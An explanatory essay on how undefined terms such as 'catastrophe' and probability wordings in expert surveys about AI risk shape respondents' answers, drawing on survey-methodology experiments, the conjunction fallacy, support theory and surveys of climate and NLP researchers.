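# How the wording of undefined catastrophe in expert surveys shapes respondents' answers

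## How people answer a question about an unspecified catastrophe

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often survey experts. The worst dangers have no past cases to count, so expert opinion fills part of the gap. Many of these surveys ask about a very bad outcome. Some researchers define that outcome carefully, while others write "catastrophe" or "extremely bad" and leave respondents to interpret the term.

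Three wordings, simplified from the kinds of question that researchers have put to experts, show the problem:

- AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century. Do you agree?
- This century, AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe no less severe than an all-out nuclear war. Do you agree?
- What is the probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than one million people by 2100?

The plain "catastrophe" wording is an undefined catastrophe question, meaning it doesn't specify which events count. Someone who thinks of a month without electricity and someone who thinks of human extinction can both tick "agree". The comparison with nuclear war narrows the range, but respondents still have to decide how bad such a war would be and whether to measure it in deaths, ruined cities or centuries of lost progress. The wording about deaths includes a severity threshold, the minimum harm that makes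 an event count. Respondents can still disagree about whether AI "causes" a death when a commander trusts a faulty system, but they at least have roughly the same event in mind.

Respondents also give different kinds of answer depending on the wording. When they accept or reject a statement, researchers usually report the agreement rate, which is the share who chose "agree" or "weakly agree". They answer a probability question with a number. Both kinds of answer are open to framing effects, which are differences that come from how researchers ask a question rather than from what respondents believe.

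### The steps of answering

*Background Papers*, written by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues for a seminar on cognitive science and survey methods, divides the respondent's task into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information from memory, making a judgment if the question calls for one, and selecting a response. People do not always follow this order, and some choose an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question.

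Their main example is a question about whether people have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Some people will count back fourteen days, while others will include the current calendar week and the one before it. Some will wonder whether a phone call to the doctor counts. The word "catastrophe" is open to many more interpretations than "two weeks" or "seen a doctor".

When a question leaves a catastrophe unspecified, people fill in the details from what they already know, mostly without noticing. A reader who learns that Thoreau borrowed an axe and went to the woods infers that he meant to build something, but would infer a murder if the borrower were Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov. Survey respondents also fill in meanings differently. Tourangeau and colleagues report that even a phrase as common as "energy crisis" had a wide range of meanings, and that different kinds of people favoured different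 ones. This complicates comparisons between groups of experts. If security researchers agree more often than linguists that AI could cause a catastrophe, they may be more pessimistic, or they may just be thinking of power grids while the linguists are thinking of extinction.

Effortmark's *Book review* of *The Psychology of Survey Response*, a later textbook by Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, lists the steps in more detail. Understanding a question includes linking its key terms to relevant concepts, and at this step respondents have to interpret the unspecified event. Retrieval includes filling in missing details. Respondents can remember a doctor's visit, but they have no AI catastrophe to remember, so they have to assemble a case from papers, films, past accidents and that week's news.

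The preceding question affects what comes to mind when respondents answer the next one. Schwarz writes in *Measurement* that respondents can rarely recall a ready-made opinion, so they form one on the spot from the information accessible at that moment. Schwarz describes a question about whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to obtain a legal abortion. Support fell when a question about a serious defect in the baby came first, because her reason seemed less serious by comparison. Among younger respondents, the difference was 19.5 percentage points. A question about extinction placed just before one about "catastrophe" could plausibly have a similar effect.

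The last step, fitting a judgment to the available answers, introduces its own error. When German respondents reported their daily television watching on a scale from "up to 2 1/2 hours" to "more than 4 hours", 37.5% reported more than two and a half hours. On a scale from "up to 1/2 an hour" to "more than 2 1/2 hours", 16.2% did. Schwarz explains the gap by respondents' assumption that researchers design scales with normal behaviour in the middle and extreme behaviour at the ends. The scale affects answers more when respondents remember the behaviour poorly. These people watched television every day, so there is little reason to expect more reliable answers about the probability of an event that nobody has seen.

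### A model of the agreement rate

A little notation separates the things that can go wrong. Let *E*ᵢ be the event that respondent *i* imagines on reading the word "catastrophe". Let *p*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ) be the probability that this respondent gives to that event, and let *c*ᵢ be a personal cutoff, the lowest probability at which the respondent is willing to tick "agree". Then:

respondent *i* agrees if *p*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ) > *c*ᵢ

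agreement rate = the share of respondents for whom *p*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ) > *c*ᵢ

The model is crude, since hardly anyone consults a cutoff consciously and some people agree out of haste or politeness. But it shows that two surveys can produce different agreement rates because respondents imagined different events, applied different cutoffs, or held different beliefs. Readers usually want to learn about the beliefs, but they can't tell from a single percentage which of the three was responsible.

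In an invented example, 100 respondents all give a 20% probability to the collapse of a country's infrastructure, 5% to an event that kills a million people, and 1% to human extinction. They all have a cutoff of 10%. They differ only in what they picture when they read "catastrophe". Forty picture infrastructure collapse, 35 picture a million deaths, and 25 picture extinction.

| Event imagined | Respondents | Shared probability | Agree at a 10% cutoff | Agree at a 3% cutoff | Agree at a 0.5% cutoff |
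|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 40 | 20% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A million deaths | 35 | 5% | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Extinction | 25 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Agreement rate | | | 40% | 75% | 100% |

At the 10% cutoff, 40% of the hundred respondents agree when the question leaves the catastrophe undefined. With the same beliefs, all of them would agree if the researchers defined it as infrastructure collapse, and none would if they defined it as extinction.

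The probability cutoffs respondents use for "plausible" distort the results just as much. The word can mean "not absurd", which a 0.5% chance might satisfy, or "a serious possibility", which might take 10% or more. Lowering the cutoff from 10% to 0.5% raises the agreement rate from 40% to 100%, again without any change in respondents' beliefs.

Cutoffs can also depend on the event. A sensible person may worry about a 1% chance of extinction but not about a 1% chance of a failed power grid. Suppose the researchers replace "plausible" with "I am concerned that", and the cutoff for concern is 30% for infrastructure collapse, 3% for a million deaths and 0.5% for extinction. Now the 60 respondents who pictured the two deadlier events agree, and the 40 who pictured collapse do not. The 60% who are concerned about a catastrophe are then entirely different people from the 40% who find one plausible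 at the 10% cutoff.

Asking for a probability would solve only part of the problem. It removes the cutoff, because respondents write down *p*ᵢ(*E*ᵢ) directly, but they would still imagine different events. The hundred respondents would give answers of 1%, 5% and 20%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 10%. They disagree only about the meaning of a word, but a reader would naturally conclude that they disagree about the risk by a factor of twenty. The median would also jump from 5% to 20% if just 20 of those who pictured a million deaths had pictured infrastructure collapse instead.

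Leaving "catastrophe" undefined can also hide disagreement. If one respondent takes the word to mean infrastructure collapse, another takes it to mean extinction, and each gives a 20% chance, their answers look the same even though they disagree deeply about the risk.

A question isolates *p*ᵢ only if it specifies the event and requires a numerical answer. To learn how much the events respondents imagine affect their answers in practice, researchers have to define the catastrophe for some respondents and not for others, and a few have done so.

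### Nested events

Two events are nested when one includes the other, and the included event cannot be the more probable of the two. For example, every event that kills more than a billion people also kills more than a million, so more than a billion deaths cannot be more probable than more than a million. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the extension rule and describe it as the simplest qualitative law of probability. The rule also applies to dates, because a disaster by 2050 is also a disaster by 2100, and to causes, because a million deaths due to AI are also a million deaths.

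In many pairs of catastrophes, either one could happen without the other. A country's infrastructure could collapse with few deaths, and a disease could kill a million people without damaging infrastructure. The respondents in the invented example believed that collapse was likelier than a million deaths, but they could have believed the reverse without contradiction. They could not consistently have believed that extinction was likelier than a million deaths, because extinction would include a million deaths.

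A broad outcome is at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, so consistent respondents will accept the broader statement at least as often if they apply the same probability cutoff to both. But the probability people require before they say they are "concerned" falls as the harm grows. More people may therefore say they are concerned about extinction than about at least a million deaths, without making a mistake.

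Taken literally, "a catastrophe" covers every event that deserves the name, so under the rule it must be at least as probable as the most likely of them. Anyone who accepts that infrastructure collapse is a catastrophe, and gives it a 20% probability, should give "a catastrophe" at least 20%. All hundred invented respondents would then agree. The example produced 40% because each respondent pictured a single event instead of considering the whole category. There is a good deal of evidence that real people don't reason from the whole category either.

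### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who described a fictitious woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student with a strong interest in discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a combination of two things to be likelier than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to a shortcut in which people judge how well a description fits Linda and report the fit as a probability.

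The paper that describes the Linda problem also includes forecasting experiments that closely resemble a catastrophe survey. In April 1982 the two psychologists asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Half of them estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll. The second event is a special case of the first, since a flood can have other causes and can happen outside California. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

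Professional forecasters did worse on a similar test at a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, where most of the 115 participants were analysts by trade. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though both events together must be less likely than the suspension alone.

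This design is the most relevant to expert surveys because each forecaster saw only one version, just as each expert usually sees only one survey's wording. Suppose one survey asks about "a million deaths caused by AI" and another about "an AI-designed virus that escapes from a laboratory and kills a million people". The virus is the narrower event, but given these results, it would not be surprising if experts gave it the higher probability.

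People find it easier to judge how likely an outcome is given its cause than how likely the two are together. Tversky and Kahneman propose that naming a cause raises estimates because the easier judgment gives a higher figure, which influences the answer. They also found that adding a cause or motive raises estimates most when it is plausible and people would not have thought of it themselves. Adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%, perhaps because people think of prices anyway. By the same reasoning, experts who have spent years on AI risk might react less to a named cause than experts who have given it little thought, but this is a guess, and the forecasters in Istanbul showed the effect despite their expertise.

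Some psychologists have objected that the Linda result is about language, since students may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", or may not hear "and" as a logician does. Tversky and Kahneman tested the bank-teller reading by having another group rate each statement separately on a scale, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the problem cannot arise in the same form in the flood and diplomacy experiments, because no group saw both statements. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues as mixed. They found the conjunction effect for Linda, with no support for the explanation from ambiguous wording, but no effect for a second character called James. Tversky and Kahneman warn that they built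 their problems to produce errors, so the percentages do not show how common such errors are in general.

They also concede that the line between a fallacy and a misunderstanding is not always clear. In one of their earlier studies, most respondents thought a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher, perhaps because they took "teacher" to exclude physical education teachers. An expert may well likewise reserve "catastrophe" for disasters that people survive and use "extinction" for the rest. If that expert gives extinction the higher probability, the answer is not a fallacy, and the questionnaire is at fault for leaving "catastrophe" undefined.

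### Support theory

A vivid cause raises the judged probability of a narrower event. A list can do the same to an event that has not changed at all. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of one event can therefore receive different numbers. Each description *A* has some amount of support, *s*(*A*), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* against an alternative *B* is then

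*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

"Unpacking" *A*, which means replacing a general term with a list of its components, normally increases both the support for *A* and its judged probability. Unpacking *B* lowers the judged probability of *A*.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, participants estimated a 58% probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other participants judged the components separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

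Doctors show the same pattern when they judge diagnoses. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital physicians the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these options covered exactly what "none of the above" covered in the short list. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, received 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

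In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians read about a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival beyond ten. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%.

Two experiments suggest that people don't inflate their estimates just because they assume a researcher wouldn't ask about something far-fetched. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the probability that a patient would survive his hospital stay, and another group for the probability that the same patient would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost exactly 100%. The formula implies this, since *P*(*A*, *B*) and *P*(*B*, *A*) always add up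 to one. Tversky and Koehler used the last digit of each participant's telephone number to decide which number of children to ask about, so the choice couldn't be a hint. The estimated percentages of couples with each number of children still added up to more than 100%.

For a catastrophe survey, this suggests that "a pandemic, a war, a loss of control over AI systems or any other catastrophe" should get higher estimates than "a catastrophe", but the effect depends on the list. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai describe earlier work by Sloman and colleagues in which people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". Sloman and colleagues propose that people interpret a broad category through its typical examples, and that an explicit list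 can push those examples aside. If the listed items are atypical and unlikely, the estimate drops. The idea that people interpret a general word through a few stock cases is about as close as the psychology of judgment comes to the *E*ᵢ of the model.

In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people gave higher estimates overall when the listed examples were dissimilar (Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city) than when they were similar (Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city). A list of three kinds of cyberattack followed by "or any other catastrophe" might therefore leave respondents thinking mainly about cyberattacks.

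Defining a catastrophe as "A or B" carries a related risk. Adding an alternative cannot make the event less probable, but Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone. The answers looked more like an average of the two likelihoods, so an unlikely alternative pulled the estimate down. Participants had not misread "or" as "one or the other but not both". A survey question about "infrastructure collapse or extinction" could therefore receive lower estimates than one about collapse alone.

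Some question formats make these errors rarer. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When Tversky and Kahneman instead asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, the error rate was 25%, and it fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A question about an AI catastrophe can't use this format because there is no comparable group of cases to count.

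Tversky and Kahneman told 96 students about a student runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4:06, and asked them to rank several possible results of his next race by likelihood. About 76% made the error of ranking a fast second half combined with a mile under four minutes above at least one of those two results alone. But no student ranked a mile under four minutes as likelier than a mile under 4:06. People seem to avoid the error when the two events are points on a single numerical scale, as a million deaths and a billion deaths are. However, the students saw both times in one list, while experts who answer separate surveys do not see both death tolls together.

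## What a definition changes in survey experiments and in a climate survey

The clearest experiments on how definitions affect survey answers use questions about bathrooms and furniture. Researchers can check how many half bathrooms a house has, so they can tell when someone has misunderstood the question, which they can't do for an AI catastrophe. The psychologists Frederick Conrad and Michael Schober studied checkable questions like these, and their results give some idea of what happens when researchers leave a term undefined.

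### Household questions with known answers

In *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, Conrad and Schober describe a laboratory experiment that they published in a journal in 1997. They took twelve questions about jobs, housing and purchases from American government surveys, which have official definitions for their main terms. Respondents answered about invented people, using floor plans, receipts and short stories, so the researchers knew every correct answer. The interviewers worked by telephone and could not see this material.

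Half of the cases fitted the question easily and half fitted it badly. One question was how many half bathrooms a house has. A respondent whose floor plan showed a small room with a toilet and a sink had no trouble. Another respondent's plan showed the same room with only one fixture, and the official definition requires two. A receipt for a floor lamp caused similar trouble when the question was about household furniture. (The official definition leaves lamps out.)

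Eleven interviewers read each question as written and left its meaning to the respondent. Another eleven could explain the official definition in their own words, whether or not the respondent asked. Over 43 interviews, the shares of correct answers were:

| | Case fits the question easily | Case fits the question badly |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 97% | 28% |
| Interviewer can explain the definition | 98% | 87% |

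The definitions made no real difference in the easy cases but tripled the share of correct answers in the hard ones. "Catastrophe" has easy and hard cases too. Nearly everyone would apply the word to a pandemic that kills a billion people, but whether it covers a month without electricity is less clear. If experts mostly have hard cases in mind, the wording matters a great deal.

The median interview lasted about 11.5 minutes when interviewers could explain and 3.4 minutes when they could not. Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today’s and Tomorrow’s Surveys* reviews a later experiment that tested quicker versions. When interviewers gave definitions only on request, respondents got 55% to 59% of the hard cases right. When interviewers could also volunteer a definition but had to read it verbatim, the figure was 66%. It reached 87% only when interviewers could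 both volunteer definitions and paraphrase them.

Giving definitions only on request works less well because people often don't ask. Even when encouraged to ask, respondents did so in only 47% of the hard cases. They have no reason to suspect that a government agency uses a familiar word like "furniture" differently than they do.

An expert filling in an online form has no interviewer to explain terms, so the on-screen experiments are more relevant. In one, respondents could click on a term to see its definition. Those who knew only that definitions were available clicked in 23% of the hard cases, while those warned that they might misunderstand the questions without the definitions clicked in 83%. *Clarifying Survey Questions When Respondents Don't Know They Need Clarification*, by Conrad and Schober, reports that accuracy was about 49% without the warning and 79% with it. If a survey put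 its definition of "catastrophe" behind a link or in a footnote, most of the people who need it would probably not read it.

Including part of a definition in the question does not reliably solve the problem either. In another on-screen experiment, respondents were asked how many people live in a house, sometimes with an added sentence saying that live-in servants count. The hard cases were about other people, such as a child away at college. The added sentence made respondents more suspicious, and they opened the full definition in 43% of the hard cases, up from 25%. But accuracy barely changed (42% without the sentence and 47% with it), perhaps because they did not read the definition after opening it.

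### Definitions in a real survey

The laboratory cases were deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often ordinary people encounter such cases. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, therefore had interviewers telephone 227 Americans at home and ask about their own housing and purchases. Each person answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart, and received no definitions the first time. In the second interview, interviewers could explain the terms to 109 people, while the other 118 again had to interpret them alone.

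When the second interview included explanations, 22% of answers differed from those in the first. Without explanations, 11% did, which is about what large government surveys find when they reinterview people and probably reflects slips of memory. Respondents who said they had bought something also listed what it was. In the first interview, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions. In the second, 95% did with explanations and 57% without.

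The misunderstandings involved everyday terms. People counted beer and wine as "whiskey or other liquors", and telephone bills as spending on "telephone or telephone accessories". One respondent said that five people lived in the home, then changed the answer to four after learning that a sister away at college did not count. All of these questions had been tested before the agencies used them.

A total can hide changes that go in opposite directions. Among the 109 people who heard explanations, 59 answers to the purchase questions went from "yes" to "no" and 31 went from "no" to "yes". Each person answered five such questions, so 90 of 545 answers changed, but the share of "yes" answers fell by only about 5 percentage points because about two thirds of the changes cancelled out. In the same way, if a definition of catastrophe leads some experts to stop agreeing and others to start, the agreement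 rate may barely move, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference.

Interviewers who could explain the terms also told people at the start that official definitions might differ from their own, and encouraged them to ask. Conrad and Schober acknowledge that their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of this warning from that of the definitions. The general result has held up, though. In a national face-to-face survey, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) found that explanations improved the answers without making them depend much more on who did the interviewing (*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*).

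A more serious limitation here is that these questions were about facts. Conrad and Schober warn against extending their results to opinions, since an interviewer who explains what "abortion" means in a question may also influence what the respondent thinks of it. They later reported that terms in opinion questions vary in meaning at least as much as those in factual ones, and in subsequent interviews that covered both kinds of question, explanations helped about equally. A probability of catastrophe is not quite a fact about the respondent or an attitude. The AI Impacts surveys, which randomly assigned different wordings to AI researchers, are a closer test.

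Conrad and Schober also consider when a short rewording could replace a long explanation. For "expenses for moving", 130 of the 139 misunderstandings came from people counting their own travel costs or do-it-yourself moves. Adding "professional" and "not including your own transportation costs" might have prevented nearly all of them. For home maintenance, people misunderstood 15 of the definition's 17 parts, so no short phrase would have been enough.

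How much a definition of "catastrophe" would help depends on how experts' readings of the word differ. If they differ mainly over scale, a severity threshold in deaths or money should remove most of the confusion. If they also differ over how long the harm must last, whether AI has to be the main cause, and whether a loss of political freedom counts, much of the confusion will remain even with a threshold. Researchers could find out by asking respondents, after they answer, what they had in mind, as Conrad and Schober did with questions about purchases.

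### What people mean by smoking

Alexandra Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad ran a similar study with a government questionnaire on tobacco. According to Conrad and Schober's review, 125 people in New York answered the questions by telephone in a laboratory, then filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire about how they had interpreted the terms. Finally, they answered the original questions again, this time with standard definitions on the page.

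The opening question was "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Although the wording is plain, some people counted marijuana, pipes or cigars, and some left out cigarettes that they had only puffed on or that someone else had bought. The survey uses the answer to decide whether to classify a person as a smoker, and differences of interpretation put 10% of respondents in the wrong group. The later article on this research, *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, covers 131 interviews and reports that 12% of respondents changed their answer once they had a definition.

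Some of that 12% might have changed their answer anyway. In the household survey, 11% of answers changed between two interviews without a definition. But those interviews were a week apart, while the smokers answered again soon after the first interview and had just described how they understood the terms. The definition is the more likely explanation for most of the changes, though a second group asked again without definitions would have shown whether it was.

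The respondents misunderstood terms far more often than they gave a wrong answer. Their understanding differed from the official definition on at least one point about 59% of the time, and when it did, their answers were unreliable 45% of the time. A lifelong non-smoker can answer a question about smoking correctly even with an odd idea of what counts as a cigarette. Similarly, an expert who thinks AI poses almost no danger will reject a statement about catastrophe however the researchers define it, and one who expects human extinction will accept it under nearly any definition. The definition should matter most for people in between, who consider some bad outcomes likely and others remote. If many experts in a survey hold such views, the definition could change the agreement rate considerably.

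Hardly anyone in the smoking study asked what the words meant, and the interviewers hardly ever offered to explain. When interviewers did explain, it sometimes didn't help and occasionally made understanding worse. A long definition of catastrophe full of exceptions could have the same effects.

### One event, two answer formats

All these experiments changed what people took a question to mean. Researchers can also describe the event in the same way but change the answer format, which can have a much larger effect.

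The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated the chances of various disasters. For its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humans would go extinct by 2100. The median was 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

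In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
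|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Extinction is about as definite as an event can be, so differences in what people imagined can hardly explain a ratio of 750,000. It also seems unlikely that the public became that much more optimistic between surveys. In the notation of the earlier model, everyone now has the same event *E*, but the number that respondent *i* reports is

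*r*ᵢ = *f*(*p*ᵢ(*E*))

where *f* stands for whatever people do to turn a belief into an answer in the required format. The model assumed that respondents simply write down their probability. For rare events this assumption was much too generous.

The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. Examples such as being struck by lightning or a newborn becoming president encourage very small numbers. A blank for a percentage may encourage whole numbers between 1 and 99, and someone who means "possible but very unlikely" might well write 5. One reader noted in the discussion below *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that people are used to percentages for elections and "1 in X" for lotteries. The television scales in Schwarz's experiment had a similar effect. Showing the rare examples and then asking for a percentage would help to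 separate the two explanations.

The experiment also does not show which number is closer to what people believe, and many of them may have had no settled probability. It does weaken the comparison between the public's 5% and the experts' 6%. Those figures are close when the public answers in percentages, but the experts did not answer in the other format.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity in the same discussion, expected that the change of format would have affected the experts less, because most of them had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the average graduate. The employee also said that the size of the effect among the public had surprised the team. The expectation is reasonable, but another participant pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be large. If the change reduced the experts'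 median by a factor of only 750, a thousandth of the ratio for the public, their 6% would become 0.008%.

In a later online exchange, a critic cited the result as proof that question wording can bias forecasts enormously. Another of the institute's researchers replied that this confuses two problems, since framing is mainly about how a question is phrased, while the 750,000-fold gap comes from the difficulty of measuring low probabilities. Both are framing effects in the broad sense, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A better definition of catastrophe addresses disagreement about what counts as one, but people who cannot express a chance of one in a million would still need practice with small probabilities.

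The institute has made better methods for eliciting low probabilities a research priority. A response to that plan, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests giving more weight to forecasters who estimate small probabilities well. This would require testing forecasters on rare events whose frequency researchers already know, and skill on such a test might not carry over to forecasts of human extinction.

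### The same loss of income, different experts

Experts can still disagree when researchers define the event and everyone answers in the same format, as a survey on climate change shows. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus interviewed nineteen social and natural scientists in depth about the economic effects of global warming. He gave them all the same warming scenarios. For the worst outcomes, he asked about a 25% loss of world income that would last indefinitely.

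This question is much more precise than asking whether warming could be "catastrophic", because it has a quantity, a threshold and a duration. A respondent who pictures a few ruined harvests can tell from the wording that this is the wrong event.

The estimates of economic impact still covered what Nordhaus called an enormous range. They also differed enormously between disciplines, especially between mainstream economists and natural scientists. Nineteen people are far too few to establish what either profession as a whole believed, and a different selection might have narrowed or widened the gap. But the survey shows that well-informed people can consider the same scenarios, answer in the same units and still give very different estimates.

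Some of the gap could still come from respondents interpreting the question differently. World income leaves out harms that have no market price, such as the loss of a species, and a biologist may be more inclined than an economist to count them anyway. Respondents can also disagree about how their societies would respond to the damage, which a threshold for lost income does not specify. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, however.

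A later dispute suggests that the rest might come from different views about tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, shifts to a different state. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) quotes a scientific synthesis which concluded that a variety of tipping points could be reached this century. Economic estimates of climate damage typically assume that none will be reached before 2100. Nordhaus cited the same synthesis to justify leaving tipping points out of the calculation, but the 2021 paper argues that it supports including them. Someone who expects the ice sheets to hold until 2100 will give a lower probability to a huge loss of income than someone who doesn't, and defining the loss more carefully won't remove that difference.

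Later work in climate economics kept the numerical threshold. Robert Pindyck's *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* proposed asking experts for the probabilities of outcomes such as a fall of 20% or more in gross domestic product (GDP), without asking about causes. Leaving out the causes has an advantage, because Tversky and Kahneman's findings suggest that a vivid story about collapsing ice sheets could raise the estimates. Pindyck planned to use the answers to calculate the social cost of carbon, the economic damage from emitting an additional ton of carbon dioxide. He would divide the damage from the extreme outcome by the cut in emissions needed to avoid it.

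When Pindyck carried out a survey of this kind, the experts' answers varied widely and implied a cost of $200 or more per metric ton. The figure fell to between $80 and $100 after he removed outliers and focused on experts who were highly confident in their answers. So even though all the experts considered the same event, a large loss of GDP, the choice of whose answers to use changed the result by a factor of two or more. Differing probability estimates don't fully explain that variation, since the experts also had to judge how far emissions would need to fall.

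The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University surveyed a larger but narrower group, people who had published on climate change in highly ranked economics journals since 1994. *95% consensus of expert economists* (dana1981, 2016) reports that 365 took part and that they agreed strongly that governments should put a price on carbon emissions. People can agree on that policy while giving very different probabilities to a disaster. Because the sample came from economics journals, the survey could not reveal a gap between economists and natural scientists like the one Nordhaus found.

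This choice of sample could also affect official estimates of the cost of carbon. Howard and Sylvan (2016), who recruited people who had published on climate change in a similar way, propose using experts' answers to set uncertain quantities in the economic models behind those estimates. A model built only on economists' answers would leave out the natural scientists' view, even if both groups had the same loss of income in mind.

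## A catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war"

Nordhaus defined the size of a climate disaster with a number, a 25% loss of world income, but researchers can also define it by comparison with another disaster. In 2022 the organisers of a survey asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, about a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause one this century. The comparison rules out a month without electricity, which makes the question more definite than one about "a catastrophe". But it is still vague enough that two specialists with the same beliefs could have given opposite answers.

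### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022, about five months before the release of ChatGPT, and published the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). Although 480 people completed the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. The organisers counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so about 5% of them answered.

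The 5% who responded were an unrepresentative sample. Of these respondents, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and only 8% lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. About three quarters followed the field on Twitter, where the organisers advertised the survey.

Respondents read statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". Michael and colleagues left out a middle option because they wanted people to pick a side. The instructions told respondents to choose a "weakly" answer even if they only just leaned that way. Those who could not pick a side could answer "insufficiently informed on the issue", "question is ill-posed" or "prefer not to say". Respondents also predicted what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement, which is why the organisers called the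 survey a metasurvey.

The 36% excludes everyone who chose one of the three other options. Michael and colleagues show these answers in a chart but do not print the numbers for the catastrophe statement. They do report that the three options together stayed below 20% on every question, so between 29% and 36% of all 327 respondents agreed, or 94 to 118 people.

Even an exact count of "ill-posed" answers would not show how many respondents found the statement ambiguous. Respondents were supposed to choose that option only if they rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or thought the statement had no coherent interpretation. A statement with several coherent interpretations is not ill-posed in this sense, and a respondent who noticed only one of them would not have seen the ambiguity.

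### What the statement leaves open

In the statement, the organisers called it "plausible" that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause" a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" by the end of this century. Respondents saw only the full sentence, according to *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the same paper. They did not see the summary label "nuclear-level catastrophe", which Fortune (2023) later used to report the result.

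Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may take "plausible" to mean possible and others likely. The word "could" weakens the claim further. Read literally, the sentence is one that respondents can agree with if they find it plausible that AI is capable of causing such a catastrophe, even if they don't expect it to.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that each person uses more familiar probability words fairly consistently, but that people differ substantially from one another in what they mean by them. These differences persist among professionals. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* describes a study in Scotland in which 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less, and one of them took it to mean that 8 slopes out of 100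 would avalanche.

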